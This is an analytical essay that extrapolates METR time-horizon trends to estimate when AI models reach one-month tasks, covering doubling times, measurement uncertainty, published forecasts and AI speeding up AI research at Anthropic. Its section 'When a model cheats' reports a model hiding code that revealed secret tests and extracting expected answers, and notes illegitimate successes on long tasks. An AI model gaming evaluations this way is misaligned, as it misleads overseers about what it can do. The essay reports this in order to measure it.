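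The upper limit, 66 hours, is much further away. METR gets its intervals from random resamples, some of which contain few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. In those resamples, the fitted curve is still above 50% at the longest task, so METR has to extrapolate to estimate the horizon. The interval for o3, whose two-hour horizon was well inside the range of the suite, ran only from 74 to 201 minutes. The Opus 4.6 interval is so wide because the suite is, as Cotra describes it, nearly saturated.

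The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy. It shows how much the estimate might vary with a different draw of tasks from the same pool, which has almost no tasks longer than 16 hours. METR's "at least" is more informative than the interval.

These wide intervals describe how much a model's horizon might change if METR started again with new tasks. All the models on TH1.1 faced the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have lengthened all their horizons together. Wide intervals therefore don't mean that the order of the models is in doubt, and Opus 4.6 could be clearly better than Opus 4.5 even though their intervals overlap.

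Saturation affects the 80% horizon less than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours, and TH1.1 still has plenty of tasks of that length. METR also knows more about how long those tasks take. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 human times (about 66) are expert estimates, used because METR had no valid timings from people attempting the task. Of these, 26 are for the 31 longest tasks, so METR had valid timings for roughly four in five of the shorter tasks but only one in six of the long ones. A forecaster who cares about 80% reliability could find TH1.1 somewhat useful even after its 50% horizons were no longer very informative, though the result would still depend on the slope of the curve.

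TH1.1 would not be able to measure 80% horizons for much longer. Eight hours is already near the limit of what it can measure, and the one-month threshold of 167 hours is far beyond it. To confirm that a model had crossed that threshold, METR would need many tasks that take a person about a month. It would not need five-month tasks, even though the model's 50% horizon would by then be around five months.

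Timing people on month-long tasks would be very expensive. METR usually has about four people attempt each task. For 20 tasks, that comes to 13,360 hours of skilled work, more than five times the total in the 2025 study. Some of those hours would go to failed attempts, which add nothing to a task's rating. Faisal reports that the human times in TH2 are mostly estimates, which is unsurprising given the expense. Using longer tasks solves the saturation problem but makes the hours on the graph's axis depend more on experts' estimates.

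### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) started measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on TH1.1. METR detected cheating, or reward hacking, more often than with any other public model it had tested on ReAct, one of its standard scaffolds. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

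METR said that the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. If METR scores a cheating run as a failure, it assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be unfair. If it scores the run as a success, it credits the model with work the model didn't do. If it drops the run, it loses evidence when it already has little. Because only about four long tasks separate a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one, a reviewer's decisions on a few tasks could halve or double the result.

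METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore measure the same model and get different horizons without either making a mistake.

### Errors in the human times

METR calculates its intervals as if each task's human completion time were known exactly. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis on the forum LessWrong treats those times as uncertain, because each task had few attempts, some attempts failed, and the times for tasks that nobody completed are rough guesses. The reanalysis includes this uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and the trend.

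Allowing for random errors in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, because METR will have rated some tasks too long and others too short, and these errors mostly cancel. They wouldn't cancel if the testers were consistently faster or slower than the professionals they represent, since every task would then be off in the same direction. ErnestScribbler considered an error of this kind as large as the typical difference between two people, which moves every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

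GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon of eight hours could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives a range of three and a half to 18 hours. More data would not entirely remove this uncertainty, because it depends partly on who counts as a "skilled person". As the first section explained, such errors hardly affect the doubling time, so a forecaster can know the growth rate fairly well and still be unsure how far the best models are from one month.

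Current horizons have known biases in both directions. Counting failed human attempts lengthens them, while timing people who already know the work would shorten them. The horizons are too long, perhaps by a large factor, if the month in the forecast means an experienced employee's month, but they may be somewhat too short if it means a newcomer's month, which is how METR defines its tasks.

### The distance to one month

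The number of doublings left before the 80% horizon reaches a work-month of 167 hours is log₂(167/h₈₀), where h₈₀ is the current 80% horizon in hours. GPT-5 was 8.6 doublings short when METR first measured it in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 was 7.2 short. The number for late 2026 depends on how one interprets the evidence about the newest models.

| Reading of the evidence | 80% horizon | Doublings to 167 hours |
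|---|---|---|
| A work week at 50%, with the ratio of ten from Opus 4.6's own curve | 4 hours | 5.4 |
| A work week at 50%, with the shared-slope ratio of five | 8 hours | 4.4 |
| A work week at 50%, with a ratio of four | 10 hours | 4.1 |
| Naam's conversion from ECI for September | 26.7 hours | 2.6 |
| A work week at 80% | 40 hours | 2.1 |

The best estimate is about four and a half doublings. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the human times would raise or lower it by 1.2 doublings. A reasonable range is two to six doublings. It would be two if the press report's work week is already an 80% horizon, and six if the true curve is as flat as Opus 4.6's and the human times are also about 50% too long.

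## Extending the trend to one month

To turn a number of doublings into a crossing date, a forecaster multiplies it by the doubling time and counts forward from the starting measurement:

crossing date = start date + doubling time × log₂(167 hours / 80% horizon on the start date)

GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. A work-month is 401 times as long, so the horizon had to double 8.65 times (log₂ 401) to reach it. At seven months per doubling, it would get there in just over five years, in August 2030. A doubling time of four months gives June 2028, and 3.6 months gives March 2028.

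The table repeats the calculation starting from two newer models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file, lists an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The eight-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra is the estimate from the previous section.

| Starting point | 80% horizon | Doublings left | At 7 months | At 4 months | At 3.6 months |
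|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 minutes | 8.65 | August 2030 | June 2028 | March 2028 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.1 hours | 5.75 | August 2029 | March 2028 | December 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 8 hours | 4.4 | April 2029 | March 2028 | January 2028 |

If a doubling time is right, the predicted crossing date should stay the same as new models arrive. The date predicted with a four-month doubling time moved by only three months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The date predicted with a seven-month doubling time moved 16 months earlier in 13 months, so forecasts made at that rate in August 2025 have needed large revisions.

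The rise from 25 minutes to eight hours works out to one doubling every 3.1 months, but this overstates the pace because GPT-5's 25 minutes was measured on the original task suite. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 55% longer on TH1.1. If its 80% horizon would also be 55% longer, the doubling time since GPT-5 is about 3.7 months.

The date now depends less on the doubling time than it did a year ago, because fewer doublings remain. Adding a month to the doubling time delays the crossing by 8.65 months in a forecast that starts from GPT-5, but by 4.4 months in one that starts from GPT-6 Astra. The starting horizon now matters relatively more. If two to six doublings remain, the range from the previous section, a 3.6-month doubling time puts the crossing between April 2027 and July 2028, and a seven-month doubling time puts it between November 2027 and March 2030.

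The date also depends on whether internal models count, because AI companies have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. According to Metavert, METR's risk report for February and March 2026 gave an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours for the best public models and three to four hours for the companies' best internal models. That is a lead of one to 1.4 doublings, or about four to five months at the recent rate. The dates here are for public models, so a company could have a model with a one-month horizon some months earlier.

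### Where the doubling times come from

The competing rates all come from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' 50% horizons against their release dates. They differ mainly in which years the forecaster includes. METR published three such rates in January 2026. The doubling time was 196 days for all leading models since GPT-2 in 2019, 131 days for models from 2023 onwards, and 89 days for models from 2024 onwards.

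The 196-day doubling time is about six and a half months, slightly shorter than the usually quoted "seven months". It also mixes old and new measurements, because METR kept the earlier horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models on TH1.1.

Much of the difference between the two shorter figures comes from a slow stretch after GPT-4. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, which is half a doubling in 14 months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 320 minutes in November 2025, which is six doublings in 18 months. A fit beginning in 2024 leaves out most of the slow stretch that a fit beginning in 2023 includes, so it covers almost only the faster growth.

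Part of that climb may have been easier than it looks. As an earlier section described, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, and the rise from five minutes to 30 accounts for 2.6 of the six doublings. But growth stayed fast after models passed that range. The 50% horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later. That is a doubling about every 100 days, over a range where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to straight.

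The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. On the original suite, METR got 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. The new suite shortened both figures by about a fifth, with a largely overlapping set of models. METR points out that the new figure since 2023, 131 days, is within the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211. It acknowledges that this is weak reassurance, because the interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have most of their tasks in common.

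The January rates were also slightly too fast because a regularisation mistake, which METR (2026) corrected in March, had inflated recent models' 50% horizons more than older models'. According to Metavert, METR's fit with the correction and several newer models gave a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. In November, after Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update, Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

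Rates for a single calendar year are less reliable still. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that August that progress had been maybe 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Five months later, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for 2024 and 2025 together, shorter than either of his annual figures. By then, more capable models had come out and METR had changed its tasks.

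A doubling time of about four months has the best support for a forecast that starts in late 2026. It agrees with METR's fit since 2023, the latest reported rate and growth since GPT-5. The 89-day figure relies on few models and a low starting point. The 196-day figure depends heavily on models that could only do tasks lasting seconds, and its projections are already well below measured results.

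### The years matter more than the success rate

The next table shows the crossing dates for a one-month horizon at both success rates, starting from GPT-5 and using METR's three doubling times.

| Doubling time | One month at 50% | One month at 80% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | December 2028 | March 2030 | 16 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | October 2027 | September 2028 | 11 months |
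| 89 days (since 2024) | February 2027 | September 2027 | 7 months |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date by seven to 16 months. Using the slowest rate instead of the fastest delays it by 22 months at 50% reliability and 30 months at 80%. Two forecasters who both require 80% reliability can therefore differ by more than two years because one began the trend line in 2019 and the other in 2024.

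The gap is smaller when the trend is extended from GPT-6 Astra, because fewer doublings remain. Starting from its estimated eight hours, the three rates give 80% crossing dates of January 2029, April 2028 and October 2027, a spread of 15 months. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the crossing by seven to 15 months, so the success rate now matters nearly as much as the choice of years.

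### The published dates

Most published extrapolations use the 50% horizon. The table lists those that give a date for one month or clearly imply one.

| Source | Success rate | Years in the trend | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 50% | 2019–2025 | around 2029 |
| Todd, March 2025 | 50% | 2019–2025 | by 2030 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | 50% | 2024–2025 | spring 2027 (implied) |
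| Metavert, October 2026 | 50% | since 2023 | mid-2027 |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | 50% | since 2023 | September 2027 |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | 50% | since 2019 | November 2028 |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | 80% | since 2023 | September 2028 |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | 80% | since 2019 | August 2030 |

Todd expected multi-week tasks at 50% reliability by late 2028 and multi-month projects two years after that. He thought higher reliability would come a couple of years later than 50%, which would put month-long tasks at 80% in the early 2030s. That lag is longer than the 14 to 18 months it would take if the 50% time horizon were four to six times the 80% horizon and both doubled every seven months. Todd added soon afterwards that OpenAI's o3 seemed to be on the faster recent trend.

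*METR Time Horizons*, a post that responded to METR's January 2026 update, used a doubling time of 3.5 months, between its figures of four months for 2024–25 and three months for 2025 alone. At that pace, models would reach 50% horizons of about six months in early 2028. Six months is 2.6 doublings beyond one month, so models would reach the one-month mark about nine months earlier. This was not the post's forecast, since its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

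Of these sources, only *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) fits the 80% horizon directly. It studies whether companies will use AI to build software that they now buy. The researchers, at the University of Utah, fitted one line to the 50% horizons in METR's TH1.1 results and another to the 80% horizons, once for models since 2023 and once for models since 2019. For tasks that take a person a work-year, their 80% dates are January 2030 and August 2032. They describe all their dates as extrapolations of a benchmark trend, not predictions of when AI could reliably build and maintain a complete software product.

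Metavert uses a doubling time of 129 days for the 50% horizon, as do Malo and colleagues, yet their dates differ by about three months, probably because they start from different points. Mythos Preview had an estimated 50% horizon of 17.4 hours in April 2026, and the 3.3 doublings from there to one month would take until June 2027, which matches Metavert's "mid-2027". Malo and colleagues extend the fitted line, which passes below Mythos Preview's estimate. Their later date is the better forecast if that model's score was lucky, and Metavert's is better if progress had sped up.

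In November 2026, Todd published a projection of a different quantity, how much of Anthropic's research AI does, based on the company's internal data (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On that trend, Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027, and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Todd says this is consistent with other methods. The 2027 dates for one-month tasks at 50% reliability fall in the same period, but the two trends are in different units, so their agreement isn't evidence that research becomes automated at a one-month horizon.

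### A separate line for 80%

On GPT-5's curve, the 80% horizon is 2.45 doublings below the 50% horizon. Adding 2.45 doubling times to a forecast for 50% gives a shorter delay than the fits by Malo and colleagues. In their fits to models since 2023, the 80% date is 12 months after the 50% date, whereas 2.45 doublings of 129 days would take about ten months. In their fits since 2019, the delay is 21 months, whereas 2.45 doublings of 196 days would take 16.

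Adding a fixed number of doublings assumes that the two lines are parallel. If each has its own doubling time, D₅₀ or D₈₀, the delay between the crossings is:

delay = D₅₀ × r + (D₈₀ − D₅₀) × n₈₀

Here r is the gap between the two horizons today, in doublings, and n₈₀ is the number of doublings left before the 80% horizon reaches one month. The second term is zero when the lines are parallel; otherwise it multiplies a small difference in slope by all the remaining doublings.

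Suppose that D₅₀ is 129 days, r is 2.45 doublings and n₈₀, the number of doublings left after Mythos Preview, is 5.75. If the lines are parallel, so that the 80% horizon also doubles every 129 days, the delay is 316 days. If the 80% horizon doubles every 138 days instead, the delay grows to 368 days, close to the 12 months in the fit since 2023. If it doubles every 120 days, the delay shrinks to 264 days. A nine-day difference in doubling time, far too small to detect in these data, moves the date by almost two months. The gap r is also uncertain, because 2.45 is the value for one model, and other models' ratios run from about four to ten, or 2 to 3.3 doublings.

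Early in 2026, the 80% and 50% horizons seemed to be separating. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon had risen quickly up to o3 and then appeared to return to its older, slower trend, while the 50% horizon kept climbing. One called this a big trend break. Metavert reproduces the figures for what happened next, all from TH1.1 and corrected for the regularisation mistake.

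| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

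From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose 2.4-fold but the 80% horizon rose only 1.4-fold. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, they rose 3.6-fold and 3.8-fold, which brought the ratio between them back near its usual value. The apparent break at Opus 4.6 looks mostly like noise in the slope of that model's curve.

That noise probably also affects the 80% line in *The Customer Is the Builder*. Malo and colleagues follow METR's rule of leaving out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The rule makes sense for the 50% line, but it removes Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours from the 80% line, even though TH1.1 can still measure that value. It also leaves Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is unusually low, as one of the last points. Starting from Mythos Preview and using 129 days per doubling gives April 2028, five months before their date of September 2028.

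If all models share one slope, as METR's tests on held-out tasks suggested, a fixed delay is more trustworthy than a separate trend line for 80% reliability. The delay should then be calculated from an average ratio, such as five, instead of GPT-5's 5.5, though this changes the date by only about two and a half weeks at the recent rate.

### How past forecasts did

Forecasts of the time horizon are recent, but several can already be checked against results, and most of those based on the long-run trend were too low. The best documented is from January 2026, when Cotra gave a median of 24 hours at 50% reliability for the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra probably reached about 40 hours by September. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be a little under 80 hours at the end of December, about three times Cotra's median.

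In January, Cotra raised the long-run trend's figure only slightly, in case growth had sped up. METR's 131-day doubling time, published two weeks later, would have given about 42 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 long software tasks at least some of the time, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's. That guess now looks somewhat high, but much closer than her January figure. METR may not be able to test it, because she also doubted then that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to measure such a horizon.

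For the 80% horizon, the clearest miss is a forecast by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In early May 2026, they expected the longest 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year, according to gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* (2026), which relays a post by @emollick. Mythos Preview had come out in April, and METR measured an early version of it at 3.1 hours. The article dates that result to late May, but Metavert notes that METR last logged an update to its page on 8 May, so the forecast may have been out of date within days.

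The best 80% horizon before Mythos Preview was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90 minutes in February. From there, doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of about four hours by the end of December, and doubling every four months about nine. The superforecasters' range fits the slower trend, though they may not have used it. gentic.news erred in the other direction by suggesting that an 80% horizon of 24 hours might arrive before the end of 2026. That would take three doublings in about eight months, and the best estimate for September was eight hours.

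Forecasts of very rapid growth in 2025 were also wrong. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August of that year, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, included a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A commenter on tdo's post read the curve as showing an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it. In METR's later data, the longest 80% horizon for that date is GPT-5.2's 66 minutes. The 80% horizon probably reached four hours between April and September 2026, four to nine months later than the curve showed.

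A doubling time of around four months has predicted the results best so far. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted, before most of those results came in, that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024. That estimate was based on only six data points, so there was good reason at the time to prefer the longer trend.

### What the intervals leave out

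Malo and colleagues estimate that AI will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability between April 2027 and February 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. They randomly resampled their set of models 10,000 times, refitted the line each time, and kept the middle 90% of the crossing dates. The interval shows how much the date depends on which models are in the fit, but it doesn't include uncertainty about each model's horizon or about which year the trend should start. Using the trend since 2019, they get November 2028, nine months after the interval ends.

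METR resamples tasks as well, so its intervals are wider for the same data, but they too are valid only if the trend continues. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days per doubling puts one-month tasks at 80% reliability between late December 2027 and August 2028. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the eight-hour starting point. A systematic error in human times of the size that ErnestScribbler considered would add or remove another 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling.

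Cheating can have a larger effect than any of these. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that often cheated on METR's tasks, Metavert reports a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and 71 hours if METR drops those runs. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is more than 270 hours, and the model had passed one work-month at 50% in June 2026. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, more than the distance left to one month at 80%. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The problem extends beyond this model, since METR's reviewers found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

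The intervals also don't account for the chance that the doubling time will change, though it has changed before. Malo and colleagues tested for such a change by fitting the 50% trend only to leading models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025. All eight of the later leading models landed above the line, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times what the line predicted. If later models had scattered evenly and independently around the old trend, the chance of all eight landing above it would have been 1 in 256.

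## Reasons the date could come earlier

If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's estimated eight hours, it reaches one month in January 2028. Some forecasters expect the doublings to get faster, because very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones, or because AI is speeding up the research that improves it. Agents may already be close to the threshold on some kinds of software project.

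### Doublings that get shorter

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest version, every doubling is shorter than the last by the same fraction, g. If the first takes D months, the second takes D(1 − g) and the third D(1 − g)². The total time for n doublings is:

D(1 − (1 − g)^n)/g

When g is zero, the total is nD, so five doublings at a constant 3.6 months each take 18 months. They take about 15 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, and about 12 if each is 20% shorter. The table also gives crossing dates for the best estimate of the distance left, 4.4 doublings from September 2026.

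| g | Time for five doublings | Crossing date after 4.4 doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | January 2028 | infinite |
| 0.04 | 16.6 months | December 2027 | 90 months |
| 0.1 | 14.7 months | October 2027 | 36 months |
| 0.2 | 12.1 months | August 2027 | 18 months |

The last column is D/g. For any constant g above zero, the formula gives an infinite horizon on a definite date, so it can only describe part of a real trend.

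Even a g of 0.2 moves the crossing less than five months earlier, because so few doublings remain. It would move the crossing about eight months earlier if six doublings remained, and only three weeks earlier if two did.

### Why the curve might bend

An AI that could do any task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is ever built, growth must become superexponential at some point. Kwa called this a good argument in the METR note of January 2026, but it doesn't establish when the growth would speed up. The horizon could grow at its present rate until it reaches a month, or a year, and speed up only after that.

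An AI could also match skilled people with a finite horizon. METR's human testers often failed the longer tasks, so people's horizons are finite too by METR's measure. The argument works only for an AI that is much more reliable than METR's testers on very long tasks.

A second argument is that a month-long project requires much the same skills as one that lasts a year or ten years. In each case, people have to remember what they have tried, notice when a plan is failing, and change it. If so, once an AI can stay coherent for a month, the length of project it can manage may double quickly until it reaches ten years. But most of those quick doublings would come after the one-month threshold. They would make the crossing date earlier only if day-long and month-long projects also required much the same skills.

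Ord's half-life model shows how steady improvement could produce this pattern. Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate and fails a task only if it doesn't catch one of them. If it improves from catching 90% of its mistakes to catching 95%, it misses half as many, and its horizon doubles. The next doubling requires an improvement to only 97.5%. At one percentage point a month, the first doubling would take five months and the second two and a half, which is a g of 0.5. But the last few mistakes may be the hardest to catch, which could cancel the effect.

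The data so far suggest a gentle bend at most. The 50% horizon doubled about 16 times between GPT-2's two seconds and GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, while the doubling time fell from roughly seven months to 3.6. If it fell smoothly, g was about 0.04, which makes the crossing date only a month earlier. It may not have fallen smoothly. METR's doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 was 89 days, and the figure reported in November 2026 was 110, whereas steady superexponential growth would make the latest figure the shortest. (The two figures come from different task suites, so the comparison is rough.)

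Nguyen and Fithian's spline is also some evidence against a bend. If long tasks were getting easier relative to one another, the spline would flatten at the long end, but it stays close to straight there. It can't rule out a bend between METR's longest tasks and one month.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published AI 2027, uses a parameter much like g in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the "automated coder", an AI that fully automates coding. The parameter, called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the coding horizon is than the last. A factor of 0.9 is similar to a g of 0.1, except that the model measures the effort for each doubling in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms)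 instead of months.

Kwa pointed out that this one parameter can move the date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that forecasters have little data for estimating it. One of the model's developers replied that the range is even wider, because the model also allows doublings to get harder. With the parameter set to 1, which makes every doubling equally hard, this developer got 2035 using their own settings, and another person got 2042. The two presumably used different values for the model's other uncertain inputs, such as the horizon an automated coder would need.

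The one-month date is much less sensitive to such a parameter, because fewer doublings remain. If an automated coder were 15 doublings away, for example, the formula above would give 54 months if g is zero and 17 months if g is 0.2. With five doublings left, the difference would be only six months.

In an early test of the idea, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, far below the AI 2027 scenario's superexponential curve. In the discussion on *tdko's Shortform*, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed that progress seemed slower than in AI 2027. But he explained that the published curve was a simplified version of the group's model. He thought GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model's central superexponential path, which reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027.

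Later models also fell short of the curve, which showed four hours for the end of 2025. They probably didn't reach that level until between April and September 2026. The delay is evidence against a steep bend in 2025, but it is little evidence for or against a gentler or later one.

The December 2025 model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, in large part because the group now expects AI to speed up AI research less before coding is fully automated. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this revision may have been too large.

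### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI systems can help researchers build the next ones, which can then help even more. Automation appears to have started speeding up AI research substantially when models could do tasks of only about a working day or less at 80% reliability. This is much sooner than Greenblatt expected in August 2025, when he thought such a speed-up might start once models could do month-long tasks. Assuming that the length of tasks models could do doubled every 170 days, he estimated that they would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years. A speed-up that began only then would do little to bring the crossing date forward.

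Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The models' rate of improvement is a better measure, and METR tried to estimate it from inside the company.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews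 and studied company data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the assumptions fit the data about equally well.

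METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

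People still direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". METR (2026) also assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

### What Anthropic redacted and what remains disputed

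Outsiders can't check most of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

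Anthropic's published estimate was lower than its private one. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

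It is still unclear whether progress has permanently sped up or made a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of growth, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger than it is. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only a factor of 1.4. METR says the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

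METR's own team did not all agree on the result. It also surprised some outside experts, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A speed-up somewhat below two therefore seems quite possible, but only unfavourable assumptions would reduce it to almost nothing.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She attributes progress to two sources, training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed one unit of progress a year, and the total then doubled to four while compute still contributed one, algorithms would have to contribute three. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress speeding up by a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments.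 If these two inputs matter equally and only labour speeds up, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine.

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten. She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

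### What the speed-up means for the crossing date

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from recent models, so it already includes much of whatever speed-up AI has provided. Applying the factor of two to the January 2028 date would count much of that speed-up twice. The date would come earlier only if the speed-up keeps growing. If the pace doubled once more, starting from September 2026, the remaining 4.4 doublings would take eight months and models would cross the threshold in May 2027.

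Cotra thinks growth could be very fast, since each improvement in AI would speed up work on the next. A naive extrapolation of that process leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Time horizons have not clearly accelerated as much as the benchmark index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, calculated that if they had, they would be doubling every one to two months. The doubling time of the 80% horizon was about 2.5 months from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview and about 3.6 months from Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra, though Astra is another company's model and its 80% horizon is only an estimate.

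Revenue creates a slower form of feedback because it pays for computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of this speedup came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. It would be a real acceleration only if Anthropic kept up its pace as the largest company.

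### New training methods

Progress can also speed up when researchers find a better way to train models. The clearest example is reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of trend to four measures of AI capability. On three of them, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. On those three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

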